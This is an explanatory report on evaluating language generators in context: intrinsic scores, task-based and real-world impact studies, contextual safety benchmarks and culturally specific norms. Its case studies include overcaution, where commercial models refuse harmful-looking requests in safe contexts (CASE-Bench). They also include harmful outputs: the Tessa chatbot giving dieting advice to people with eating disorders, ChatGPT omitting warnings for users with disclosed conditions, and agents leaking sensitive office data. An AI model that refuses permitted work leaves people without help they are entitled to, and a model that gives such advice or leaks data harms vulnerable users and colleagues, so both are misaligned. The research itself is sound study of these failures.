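# Judging generated language in its setting: the limits of intrinsic benchmark scores and how to measure real-world effects

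## What intrinsic, extrinsic and impact evaluation measure

A language generator is a system that produces text for people to read, such as a letter-writing program from the 1990s or one of today's large language models. Researchers have developed three broad ways to evaluate generators. Intrinsic evaluation judges the output itself. Extrinsic evaluation measures the output's effects, good or bad, on the people who use it. Impact evaluation is a kind of extrinsic evaluation that measures the change a system already in service causes among its real users.

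Most published scores are intrinsic, which means they describe a text apart from its setting. The setting is the product, task, readers, language and community in which people use the text. Whether a text is acceptable, or fit to give to particular readers, depends on its setting and on the community's language norms, the shared expectations about what people may say, to whom and how. How much we can learn about acceptability from a score therefore depends on what the evaluator measured.

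Between March and June 2024, clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital could answer patients' online messages starting from drafts by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) includes a translation of one draft, written for a patient who had had stomach flu and was about to send in a stool sample. According to the draft, norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, and it would be best to send the sample after that. The doctor kept the point about three weeks but told the patient to wait four, opened with sympathy, explained what might follow from a high test value and wished the patient well.

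### Scoring the text

The easiest evaluation to run compares the draft with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. A formula called a metric turns the comparison into a number. BLEU and ROUGE, long the standard metrics for generated text, count the words or short runs of words two texts share. BLEU measures precision, the share of the generated words that also occur in the reference, while ROUGE, in its recall form, measures the share of the reference's words that also occur in the generated text. In the English version of the norovirus reply, a program that counts words would treat the draft's "three" and the doctor's "3" as a mismatch, although they mean the same. It would also give the disagreement over when to send the sample no more weight than an extra "the".

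Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues computed the single-word versions of both metrics for 919 messages. The median ROUGE score between draft and sent reply was 0.86 out of 1 when clinicians started from the draft and kept at least a tenth of its wording, and 0.16 when they started from a blank page. The same model, under the same instructions, wrote the drafts in both groups. Part of the gap arises because the researchers selected the first group by its word overlap, and because clinicians probably passed over the weaker drafts. But the score also depends a good deal on how the reference reply was written, since editing leaves many of the draft's words in place, while a doctor who writes afresh rarely chooses the same ones.

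A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs, with a standard way of scoring the outputs, that many developers use to repeat the same evaluation. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, break it down into a task for the model to perform, a dataset of test cases and a metric that summarises performance on them.

Some intrinsic scores are named after real-world effects. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study, used 146,000 conversations from the patient portal of a large American hospital to compare model-written replies with the ones clinicians had sent. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing such drafts than writing the replies themselves. The researchers predicted editing time from how much the texts differed, which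 is a different kind of evidence from timing physicians as they work.

Evaluators can also have people rate a text, either by scoring qualities such as fluency, accuracy or empathy on a scale or by marking errors. With a model as judge, a language model does the scoring. Both methods are intrinsic. This is true of human ratings even though a person reads the text, because the rater only has to say what the text is like, and nothing depends on the answer. *That's Nice... What Can You Do With It?* (Belz, 2009) lists ratings by trained assessors among the basic intrinsic techniques and reserves "extrinsic" for effects on something outside the system, such as how well people perform a task.

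Even experts can give higher ratings to a presentation that helps them less. Belz cites a 2005 experiment by Law and colleagues in which doctors saw the same medical data as graphs and as written descriptions. They rated the graphs more highly but made better diagnoses from the texts. In another study she cites, participants rated over-long descriptions of an object as highly as concise ones, but were worse at identifying the object from the long ones.

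### Measuring what the text does

An extrinsic test gives the text to people who use it for a task and measures how well they do. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises one that Biro and colleagues ran in 2025 on replies to patients. They showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors, and examined what the physicians changed before sending. The physicians missed about two thirds of the errors. Rating the drafts alone could not have produced that figure, because it depends on the readers as well as the drafts.

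In *We need more extrinsic (task) evaluation!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2022) describes the purpose of extrinsic evaluation as finding out whether a generator achieves its communicative goal. If the goal is to support decisions, the test is whether people decide better with the system. Comparing them with people who decide without it gives the clearest answer, though Reiter also welcomes weaker designs. Some developers replace participants with a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of the human user. Such a test has the form of an extrinsic evaluation but includes no person whom the text could affect.

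Once a generator is in service, an evaluator can measure outcomes among its real users. An outcome is the real-world quantity that a study measures, such as a correct decision, time spent or an injury avoided. The study in the Dutch hospital measured the time from last viewing the message to sending the reply. Clinicians took a median of 153 seconds when they kept at least a tenth of the draft and 157 seconds when they began with a blank reply, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a draft, they spent less time composing (74 seconds against 88) but took longer to begin (53 against 34), presumably because they also had to read the draft. The clinicians decided when to use a draft, so the two sets of messages may have differed, and the comparison does not show how much time the drafts save or add. An A/B test, an experiment in a live product in which users randomly see one of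 two versions, would remove this source of doubt.

Research on AI-drafted replies in other hospitals shows that different kinds of evaluation can give very different results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 such studies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. Evaluators often rated the AI replies as comparable to clinicians' own, and sometimes as better. In pilots with real use, uptake was low and time savings were inconsistent.

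*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these pilots. In one, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. In the other, by Garcia and colleagues, clinicians used a fifth of the drafts and saved no time, but they reported a lower task load and less exhaustion, which an evaluation that measured only time would have missed.

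A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict results in the use that matters. The patient-message studies give reason to doubt that good ratings predict time savings, but they do not measure this relation directly because the ratings and the pilots come mostly from different studies.

In 2022 Reiter still used "extrinsic" both for experiments in artificial settings and for measurements of real outcomes. Reiter (2026), in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, treats impact evaluation as a separate category and explains the difference with two studies of software that summarises medical consultations. In the earlier study, Moramarco and colleagues had clinicians listen to mock consultations, with an actor as the patient, and timed how long they took to correct summaries by several systems. Moramarco later timed doctors as they corrected a single deployed system's summaries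 of their own consultations with real patients during the working day. Both studies measured correction time, but only the later one is an impact evaluation, because its summaries were used in real care. Impact evaluation gives researchers less control, because several systems can be tested on identical cases in a laboratory, whereas deployed systems usually have different users.

Reiter also holds that impact evaluation escapes Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, because it measures what people care about. This seems too generous, since people can care about more than what is measured. Minutes per message are easy to log, but a hospital also wants correct and considerate answers, and a team that focuses on reducing minutes can make its answers less correct and less considerate.

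### Where the distinction comes from

Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) concluded in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, a University of Cambridge technical report, that evaluation methods needed much more development, particularly to take proper account of systems' tasks and settings. Spärck Jones and Galliers's book of the same title, which later writers date to 1995 or 1996, is the usual source for the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation. It starts from the idea of a "set-up", a system together with the setting in which it is used. Intrinsic criteria relate to a system's objective, and extrinsic criteria relate to its function, the part it plays in the purpose of the set-up, according to passages from the book reproduced in *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a summary of a talk by Spärck Jones.

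*Solving the Task but Not the Problem* (Braun, 2026) evaluated customer-support software that recognises what an incoming email is about, so that staff can answer it faster. Under these definitions, the software's objective was recognition, which it performed with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.90 on test data. Its function was to speed up answers, but the average handling time per email did not measurably improve.

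Under the original definitions, however, whether a criterion is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary of the system. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and the ease with which human editors can correct it is an extrinsic one. If the system includes the editors as well as the program, the speed at which they produce a final text becomes intrinsic, and the extrinsic criterion is the value of that text for some further purpose, such as scanning the literature. Spärck Jones (1994), in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, imagines a program that teaches architecture students to design houses. When the students and the program are evaluated together, she classes a study of how fast the students learn as intrinsic.

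Later work drew the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation at the text itself. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann et al., 2022) defines intrinsic approaches as those that evaluate a text by itself, and extrinsic approaches as those that measure how it affects people performing a task. Under this definition, the students' learning would be an extrinsic measure. The meaning of "benchmark" has also changed. Spärck Jones used the word for the best current performance, against which to compare a new system.

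She thought intrinsic evaluation had limited value for generic systems, which serve no single application, and called for extensive extrinsic evaluation in a variety of environments. Her warning still applies, because general-purpose chatbots fit her description of a generic system better than the language processors of the early 1990s that she had in mind.

### A different "intrinsic" in research on bias

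Researchers who study bias in language models also use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but for a different contrast, and Lum and colleagues describe how its meaning has changed with the technology. In early work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, an intrinsic measure used only the embeddings. For instance, it could show whether the embedding for "he" was closer than the one for "she" to the embeddings for certain occupations. An extrinsic measure assessed bias in a system that used the embeddings for a task, such as detecting hate speech. When large language models arrived, some researchers also called tests intrinsic if they relied on the probabilities that a model assigns to words in sentences that can evoke stereotypes. Later, some called a test intrinsic if it was run before fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to a particular task,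 and extrinsic if it was run afterward. By that definition, BBQ, a popular benchmark of questions designed to bring out stereotypes, can be either intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on when the evaluator runs it.

Lum and colleagues argue persuasively that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation has blurred. Given the unfinished sentence "Sailor is", an evaluator can extract the probability that the next word will be male or female, which looks like an intrinsic measure. Another evaluator can let the model complete the sentence many times and count the male and female words, which looks like a task and hence extrinsic. With enough completions, the two methods give the same number. Extrinsic tests can also be unrealistic. Few users would ask a model to guess, from almost no information, whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, and Lum and colleagues tested experimentally whether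 such questions predict bias in more realistic writing.

This report uses "intrinsic", "extrinsic" and "impact evaluation" as they are used in the evaluation of generated text. An intrinsic evaluation assesses the output itself, whether with a metric, a model or a panel of doctors, and whether or not the generator has had further training. An extrinsic evaluation measures an effect on people who use the text, and it is an impact evaluation when those people are the real users of a deployed system. A bias benchmark that scores a model's answers is therefore intrinsic, even when bias researchers call it extrinsic. Measures on embeddings fit none of these categories because they don't assess text.

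### From linguistic argument to model judges

Numerical evaluation of generators became normal only within the last few decades. *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026) reports that none of the 25 papers at the field's 1990 international conference contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. Researchers defended their designs on linguistic or engineering grounds, arguing for example that a grammar coped better with dependencies between distant words. By 2000 they were trying metrics, human ratings and task-based tests. By 2010 BLEU and ROUGE had become the standard for translation and summarisation, and research groups competed in shared tasks, in which every system tackles the same problem and is scored the same way. Large language models then made comparison with human reference texts less useful, because their output may be better than the reference. Evaluators turned to model judges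 and to experts who annotate specific errors. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026) tracked the change by searching 24,291 papers for keywords, so its counts depend on the papers' wording. Before 1990, between 38% and 83% of the papers in each five-year period reported no evaluation. Since 2018, the share with some human evaluation has stayed between 34% and 42% a year. Papers with a model judge rose from 19 in 2023 to 224 in 2025, and 38.6% of the papers that used one reported no human evaluation. Reiter estimates that studies of real-world impact make up about 0.1% of the field's literature.

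## Why the same text can be acceptable in one setting and harmful in another

An intrinsic score helps someone choose a generator only if the texts that were acceptable in the evaluation are also acceptable where people will read them. They often are. A garbled sentence, for example, is as unwelcome in a news summary as in a customer-service chat. But the same advice can suit one reader and endanger another, and a score can capture some of this difference only if it takes the setting into account.

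### The Tessa chatbot

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, was closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had struggled with one herself for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with these disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the answer included resources for "healthy eating habits". When Maxwell asked for more detail, Tessa recommended losing 1 to 2 pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. By her account in *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*, it also suggested regular weigh-ins and measuring body fat with calipers.

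Maxwell said that this might sound benign to most people, but that a focus on losing weight fuels an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline less than a day after Maxwell sent in her screenshots. In a statement quoted in Fortune (2023), NEDA acknowledged that the chatbot "may have given information that was harmful", and its chief executive said that such content was against NEDA's policy. Maxwell was trying the chatbot out, and none of these reports identifies a patient who followed the advice and came to harm. They show that the advice broke NEDA's own norms, but only evidence about readers could show whether it hurt anyone.

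The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built an earlier version of Tessa, which could give only prewritten answers. Two small studies found that this version reduced people's concerns about their weight, according to the television station KSHB. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, added a feature that generated new answers. Cass's chief executive says that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA says that nobody told it. The studies tested the earlier version, not the one that Maxwell used.

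The new feature may not have been the only problem. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder association, had reported that Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with fruit. Cass attributes that answer to the prewritten text, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. The advice is unremarkable as general health information, but Ostroff objected because it encouraged people with eating disorders to sort foods into good and bad.

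### What a score of the text alone cannot do

Tessa's advice about calories might be acceptable in a fitness app for healthy adults but not in a service for people with eating disorders. A score that depends only on the text is the same in every setting. If every score above some threshold counts as a pass, the advice either passes in both settings or fails in both, so the verdict is wrong in one of them. A better metric, a stronger model judge or a larger panel of raters would not fix this if given only the text, because the two cases differ only in their setting.

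If a text is acceptable in some settings and harmful in others, no single verdict on it can be right in every setting. This does not mean that such verdicts are usually wrong. If a text is acceptable in a share *p* of its uses, the best verdict based on the text alone is wrong in a share equal to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. For advice that suits 98 readers in 100, that is 2%. The error rate peaks at 50% when the advice suits half of its readers, and falls to zero when it suits all or none of them.

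An evaluator can also choose the setting in advance. A program that rejects all weight-loss advice checks only the text, yet it would have correctly rejected Tessa's answers to Maxwell. The argument therefore applies to scores from one setting that people use in another, such as when they choose a product based on general benchmark results.

### How often the verdict changes

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the acceptability of health and personal finance advice varies with the reader. The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro six questions on each of eight themes, without giving any details about the person asking. Professionals from the two fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge model then rated every answer for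 safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile.

The answers scored about 5 ("safe") when judged for a generic user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when judged for highly vulnerable people. For people with low vulnerability they scored 5 to 6, so the generic rating was about right or slightly too strict. Because the text was identical each time, the differences in score came from what the judge knew about the reader.

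Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same rubric to real conversations donated for research by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The comparison covers 5,657 health conversations by 427 people who had revealed something relevant about themselves in earlier chats. A judge model rated ChatGPT's replies twice, first with only the last few exchanges for context and then with a profile compiled from the earlier chats. In every country, 25% to 26% of the conversations first rated low-risk were rated high-risk with the profile, while only 6% to 10% of those first rated high-risk were then rated low-risk.

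Fitness advice, which had looked relatively safe, changed most, with the share of high-risk conversations rising by 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or lifting heavy weights carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious risk for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

These two studies support each other less than they might seem to, because they share a rubric and both rely on model judges. Kempermann and colleagues did not check their judge against experts. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, one author read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without a profile and found a concrete fault in each, but this does not test the ratings that used profiles. A judge given a list of someone's illnesses may rate any advice more cautiously. General caution is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the effect differed by subject. After adjustment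 for the first rating, the odds of becoming high-risk were 3.2 times as high for fitness advice as for general health information, and 1.9 times as high for questions about symptoms.

The one-in-four figure therefore estimates how often a model judge's verdict changes, not how often users are injured, and it comes from users whose conversations were already riskier than average. Even if the true figure were half as large, a quality score that doesn't account for the reader would be a poor guide for a health service.

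### Why acceptability varies

The same text can be acceptable in one setting and harmful in another partly because people use words to do different things. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) use a standard classification of utterances to show that each kind has its own test of success. An assertion, such as "It's raining" in answer to a question about the weather, is true or false. A directive, such as "Seek out therapy immediately", must recommend a suitable way to reach a goal the listener has reason to pursue. A promise succeeds if the speaker keeps it. They conclude that there is "unlikely to be a single evaluative yardstick" for everything a chatbot produces.

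The figures in Tessa's advice might pass a fact-check as claims about how people lose weight, but the advice fails as instructions to somebody with an eating disorder because losing weight is the wrong goal. An evaluator who checked only whether the statements were true would miss this.

Whether a text is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare three domains. Scientific discussion aims at knowledge, so it requires evidence and precision, although a school textbook may simplify more than a journal article. Democratic debate needs civility so that people who disagree can cooperate. In creative writing, originality matters more than truth, and a fictional character may rage or make promises that a customer-service chatbot should avoid. Real conversations often mix these purposes. Political satire, for example, deliberately breaks the rules of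 civility, so an evaluator can't determine which norms apply just by labeling a prompt "political".

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts from communities instead of kinds of utterance. In this theory, a norm exists where a community's customary approval and disapproval encourage some behaviour. Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two apps, "Tech Support" and "Comedy Writing Assistant", that run on the same language model. Either app could do the other's job, but a user who opens the comedy app has accepted its norms and has little ground to complain about a joke that would be out of place in the support app. They argue that one standard for all apps would produce a "lowest common denominator" that satisfies nobody.

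Norms also depend on the occasion, people's roles and culture. Talking loudly in a cinema during the film is rude. A man may joke about his own father's failings, but a friend who agrees too heartily may cause offence.

The theory creates two difficulties for evaluators. First, some norms are implicit. Members of a community recognise violations but cannot state the rule. Most people notice when a stranger stands too close, for example, but few could say what the right distance is. A rubric contains only what its author could put into words, so it will tend to miss such norms. Second, behaviour can be appropriate and still be bad. Leibo and colleagues point out that whole societies once considered slavery appropriate. A text can therefore satisfy every norm of its setting and still do harm, so evaluators have to consider harm as well as appropriateness.

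The two accounts disagree about how much all settings have in common. Leibo and colleagues reject the search for a core morality that everyone shares. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that some general rules of conversation, formulated by the philosopher Paul Grice, hold to a degree across domains. Under these rules, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, say only what they have reason to believe, be relevant and be clear. The context determines how much information is enough and what counts as clear.

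For evaluation, the more moderate view seems closer to the evidence. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's comparison, roughly half of the ratings did not change when the judge saw the user's profile. General tests of quality can therefore be informative, provided evaluators add tests for the setting.

### What a description of the setting has to include

To add such tests, an evaluator has to know which facts about a setting matter. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, distinguish three kinds of context:

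- **Textual context** is the text being scored together with whatever came before it. "They should all be killed" is alarming alone, but not after "I launched experiments with a bug in them."
- **Application context** is what the generator is for and how people reach it. Wording that is fine in the summary of a news article may be unsuitable in a customer-service chat.
- **Social context** includes culture, geography and history, as well as attributes of the users such as their language or their experience with technology.

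Tessa's application context was enough to rule out tips on losing weight, since an evaluator needed to know only that the chatbot belonged to an eating-disorder association. The textual context also counted against them, because Maxwell's first message mentioned eating disorders. Other users said that Tessa kept recommending dieting even after they had told it about an eating disorder, according to Patient Safety Learning's *USA* (2023), a summary of a BBC report. But the application context of a general-purpose chatbot reveals little about who is asking. A fasting plan may be dangerous because of an ulcer that the user mentioned weeks earlier or never mentioned.

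Rauh and colleagues also ask whether a text could hurt the people it is about, its reader, the person it appears to come from, or society in general. They classified 17 benchmarks for harmful text. Most used short passages, and nearly all considered harm to the people the text was about. Only four considered harm to the reader, who would be the main concern on a helpline. One reason is that a text may harm some readers and not others, and evaluators usually don't know who will read it.

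### Benchmarks that include the setting

A benchmark can avoid the logical objection to text-only scores by taking the setting as an input. If the score is *s(y, c)*, a function of both the text *y* and the setting *c*, Tessa's advice can score high in a fitness app and low on an eating-disorder service. The studies with user profiles already score text this way, and several benchmarks now do too.

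Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) based *CASE-Bench* on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the released data, the benchmark takes 450 harmful-looking requests from an earlier test of when models refuse, and pairs each with one context meant to make it safe and one meant to make it unsafe. About 21 crowd workers judged each of the 900 items, and the majority verdict became the correct answer. Sun and colleagues set the number of workers with a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a difference reliably. Context clearly affected people's judgments (p < 0.0001).

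A judge that ignored the context would give the same verdict on both halves of a pair, so it would be right exactly half the time if the majority always agreed with the intended labels. The seven models in the released data, all from around 2024, matched the majority on 77.8% (GPT-4o) to 89.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of items. Even these older models could therefore make considerable use of a written description of the setting.

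Some of the errors were overcautious. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in safe contexts, particularly among commercial models. A benchmark that shows only the request can reward excessive caution, because refusing a harmful-looking request seems prudent when nothing is known about the person making it. A chatbot on an eating-disorder service that refused every question about food would avoid Tessa's mistake but be of little use.

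CASE-Bench tests whether models can judge a request in context, but not whether they write suitable answers. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that also draws on contextual integrity, comes closer to testing that. It simulates office tasks in which an AI agent retrieves internal information and has to pass on what the recipient needs while leaving out what is sensitive. For example, a sentence about a colleague's salary may belong in a message to one person but not another. Privacy failures were common in the leading models tested, and using larger models sometimes made the leaks worse.

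Results also depend on whether the benchmark gives the context to the judge or to the generator. In the first experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, only the judge saw the user's profile, so the generators could not adapt their answers to it. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which they added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. For highly vulnerable people, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, largely because the two lists overlapped.

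Generators can also fail to use the information they have about a user. In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually disclosed an ulcer, an operation or suicidal thoughts somewhere in the chat history. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the person but did not add a warning or suggest seeing a doctor. To detect this failure, an evaluator has to give the generator the same history it will have in use. A safeguard that depends on a user's medical history has a drawback, though, because somebody has to store that history.

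### What including the setting leaves unsolved

A benchmark that includes settings still covers only some of them, and its headline score depends on how many prompts come from each. Suppose 95% of a benchmark's prompts are general and 5% are clinical, and that questions on an eating-disorder helpline resemble the clinical ones. Suppose also that two generators have the following shares of acceptable answers.

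| Generator | General prompts | Clinical prompts | Whole benchmark | Helpline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% | 95.1% | 40% |
| B | 94% | 96% | 94.1% | 96% |

A's overall score is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1, and B's is 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 96 = 94.1. A buyer who went by the overall score would choose A, but in a thousand helpline conversations with one answer each, A would give 600 unacceptable answers and B 40. The ranking depends on the mix of prompts, and B scores higher overall once more than one prompt in 15, or about 6.7%, is clinical.

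Each verdict in this example is correct, and the mistake comes from averaging them. Publishing the clinical score separately would correct it, but only to the extent that the categories are narrow enough. Suppose one clinical prompt in ten concerns eating disorders. If all of B's clinical failures were on those prompts, B would score 96% on clinical prompts overall but only 60% on the ones about eating disorders.

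Real benchmarks have gaps of this kind. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 benchmarks for items relevant to a described use. For writing programming functions, the items it retrieved were mostly in Python, and the ranking of models changed from one subset to another. A team working in another programming language would learn little from the overall result.

A benchmark score does not justify a conclusion about an untested setting unless there is some reason to think that the generator behaves similarly there. In principle, an evaluator can test that setting directly. Kempermann and colleagues warn that covering every combination of user and situation may be unmanageable, but this is mainly a problem for those who want one score for all purposes. A helpline needs to cover only its own callers and their questions.

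Adding more prompts would not settle who decides which answers are correct. CASE-Bench's crowd workers were not necessarily the people the answers would affect, and Maxwell's remark about the "general listener" suggests why that matters. If most of the public found Tessa's tips harmless, a generator that gave them would get full marks. Recruiting more members of the public would measure the majority's view more precisely, but would not bring it any closer to the patients' view. Such a benchmark cannot be more accurate about acceptability than the verdicts in its answer key. This limit disappears if the judges would agree with the people affected, or if the evaluator recruits judges who know the norms. The difficulty is greater when norms differ between cultures or within the affected group.

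Harm also depends on what readers do next. Kempermann and colleagues define the safety of advice as how safe it is for a person who acts on it. This is reasonable to rate, but many people don't act on advice. They may ignore it, ask a friend or see a doctor. The chance that advice causes harm is roughly the chance that the reader follows it multiplied by the chance of harm if they do. A judge with a good description of the setting may be able to estimate the chance of harm from following the advice. Whether the reader follows it depends on factors like how much they trust the chatbot, how persuasive the wording is and whether other help is available. Harm can also depend on earlier turns of the conversation, in which users may leave out facts that the generator needed.

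By definition, an intrinsic score cannot measure this harm, though it may predict it. Similarly, Rauh and colleagues say that a benchmark that counts the conspiracy theories a model produces may approximate their effect on democracy but does not measure it. Evaluators can learn how good the approximation is only by comparing scores with outcomes.

Even with perfect safety ratings, the generator with the better rating can harm more people. Suppose that one generator's advice would harm 10% of the people who followed it, but it sounds so hesitant that only 5% of readers do. Another's would harm 2% of those who followed it, and 60% of readers do because it sounds confident. The second generator would deserve the better safety rating, yet it would harm 12 readers in every thousand, compared with 5 for the first.

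## Finding out which language norms apply and who should judge

Testing a generator in its setting requires judges who know the norms its readers will apply. Judges who do not know these norms can approve a text that is fluent, accurate and polite by their own standards but unacceptable to the readers.

### How norms differ between communities

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying, but many foreigners would say thank you and get out. This is an example of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people repeat offers, refuse them at first and play down compliments. Whether to refuse depends on the situation. An employee should at first decline a coffee from the boss, but a chief executive who declines a traditional tea that an employee has brought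 for everyone may seem disrespectful.

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built a benchmark of 450 such role-plays. Each gives the place, the speakers' roles and an opening remark, and the model has to reply. GPT-4 then judged whether the reply met an expectation the researchers had taken from academic and cultural sources and checked with native speakers. For a human baseline, 11 people from each of three groups answered 30 of the role-plays. One group was heritage speakers, who learned the language at home in another country.

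| Who replied | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The models did about as well as people who did not know the custom, and an ordinary politeness score would not have shown this. A classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of those replies met the Persian expectation.

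The failure was also fairly easy to reduce. DeepSeek V3's score where taarof was expected rose from 36.6% to 68.6% when the researchers wrote the prompts in Persian instead of English. Training Llama 3 on examples of good and bad replies raised its score from 37.2% to 79.5% on role-plays it had not seen, but someone had to know the norm to write those examples.

Forms of address cause similar problems. Korean speakers choose a level of speech that reflects their relationship with the listener. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a Korean user who wrote to ChatGPT informally and felt a little offended when it answered informally, because the user had thought of it as an assistant. The paper adds that emails to a superior in Korea often begin with a remark about the season or the weather. A rater who values directness might mark down such an opening as padding.

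Outsiders may mistake a community's friendly use of humour and taboo words for insults. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a study of tweets by prominent American drag queens. A toxicity-scoring service rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The queens were trading mock insults, a friendly practice that helps members of their community cope with hostility.

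### What a pooled rating hides

Suppose 100 people rate a reply. Eighty belong to community A, where 90% accept it, and 20 belong to community B, where 20% do. The pooled acceptance rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%, which might seem good. But in a product made for B, four in five readers would find the reply unacceptable.

The pooled figure depends on the mix of raters on the panel. With equal numbers from A and B it would be 55%, and with the proportions reversed it would be 34%. Reporting the groups separately solves this problem but shows how little evidence there is about B. If 4 of 20 raters from B accept the reply, the true acceptance rate in B could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. That is precise enough to reject the reply, but not to compare it with a slightly better one.

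*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is a study of disagreement between communities about what is offensive. Its 4,309 participants came from 21 countries in eight regions, with at least 500 from each region. Each participant rated how offensive they found 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale. At least three people in every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

Some comments split the regions evenly. One grouped abortion and same-sex marriage with theft and asked whether public support for them changed God's law. Most raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups called it offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced countries of East Asia did not. If a team had hired all its raters in one region, its answer key would have depended on which region it chose. Regions disagreed most about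 comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

People from the same region also disagreed with each other. Agreement among raters within a region ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between raters from different regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. When the researchers grouped people by their moral values instead, agreement was 0.18 in one group and 0.07 in another. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comments, half of which earlier raters had found contentious. Even so, a rater's region predicts their verdict poorly, and with as few as three raters per region, one person can reverse a region's majority on a comment.

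Davani and colleagues warn against treating one cultural group's ratings as more correct than another's. An evaluator can respect that warning and still recruit raters only from the group a product is made for, because they can show how the product's readers will take the text, whether or not their taste is better than another group's.

### African American English and the toxicity classifiers

Raters who do not know a community's norms can pass their mistakes on to automatic metrics. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections, totalling about 125,000 tweets, that crowd workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. Researchers widely used these collections to train classifiers, which label new text automatically. Sap and colleagues estimated from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English,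 a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them.

They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English associated with white Americans. The second wrongly marked tweets as abusive at rates of 26% for African American English and 4.5% for the English associated with white Americans.

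Checking accuracy by dialect would not have revealed the bias. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others. Given the 46% error rate, this is possible only if the crowd workers had labelled close to nine tenths or more of the dialect tweets offensive. A classifier could therefore score well by calling nearly all of them offensive. Perspective, a public tool for detecting toxicity, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of the dialect consider both sentences harmless.

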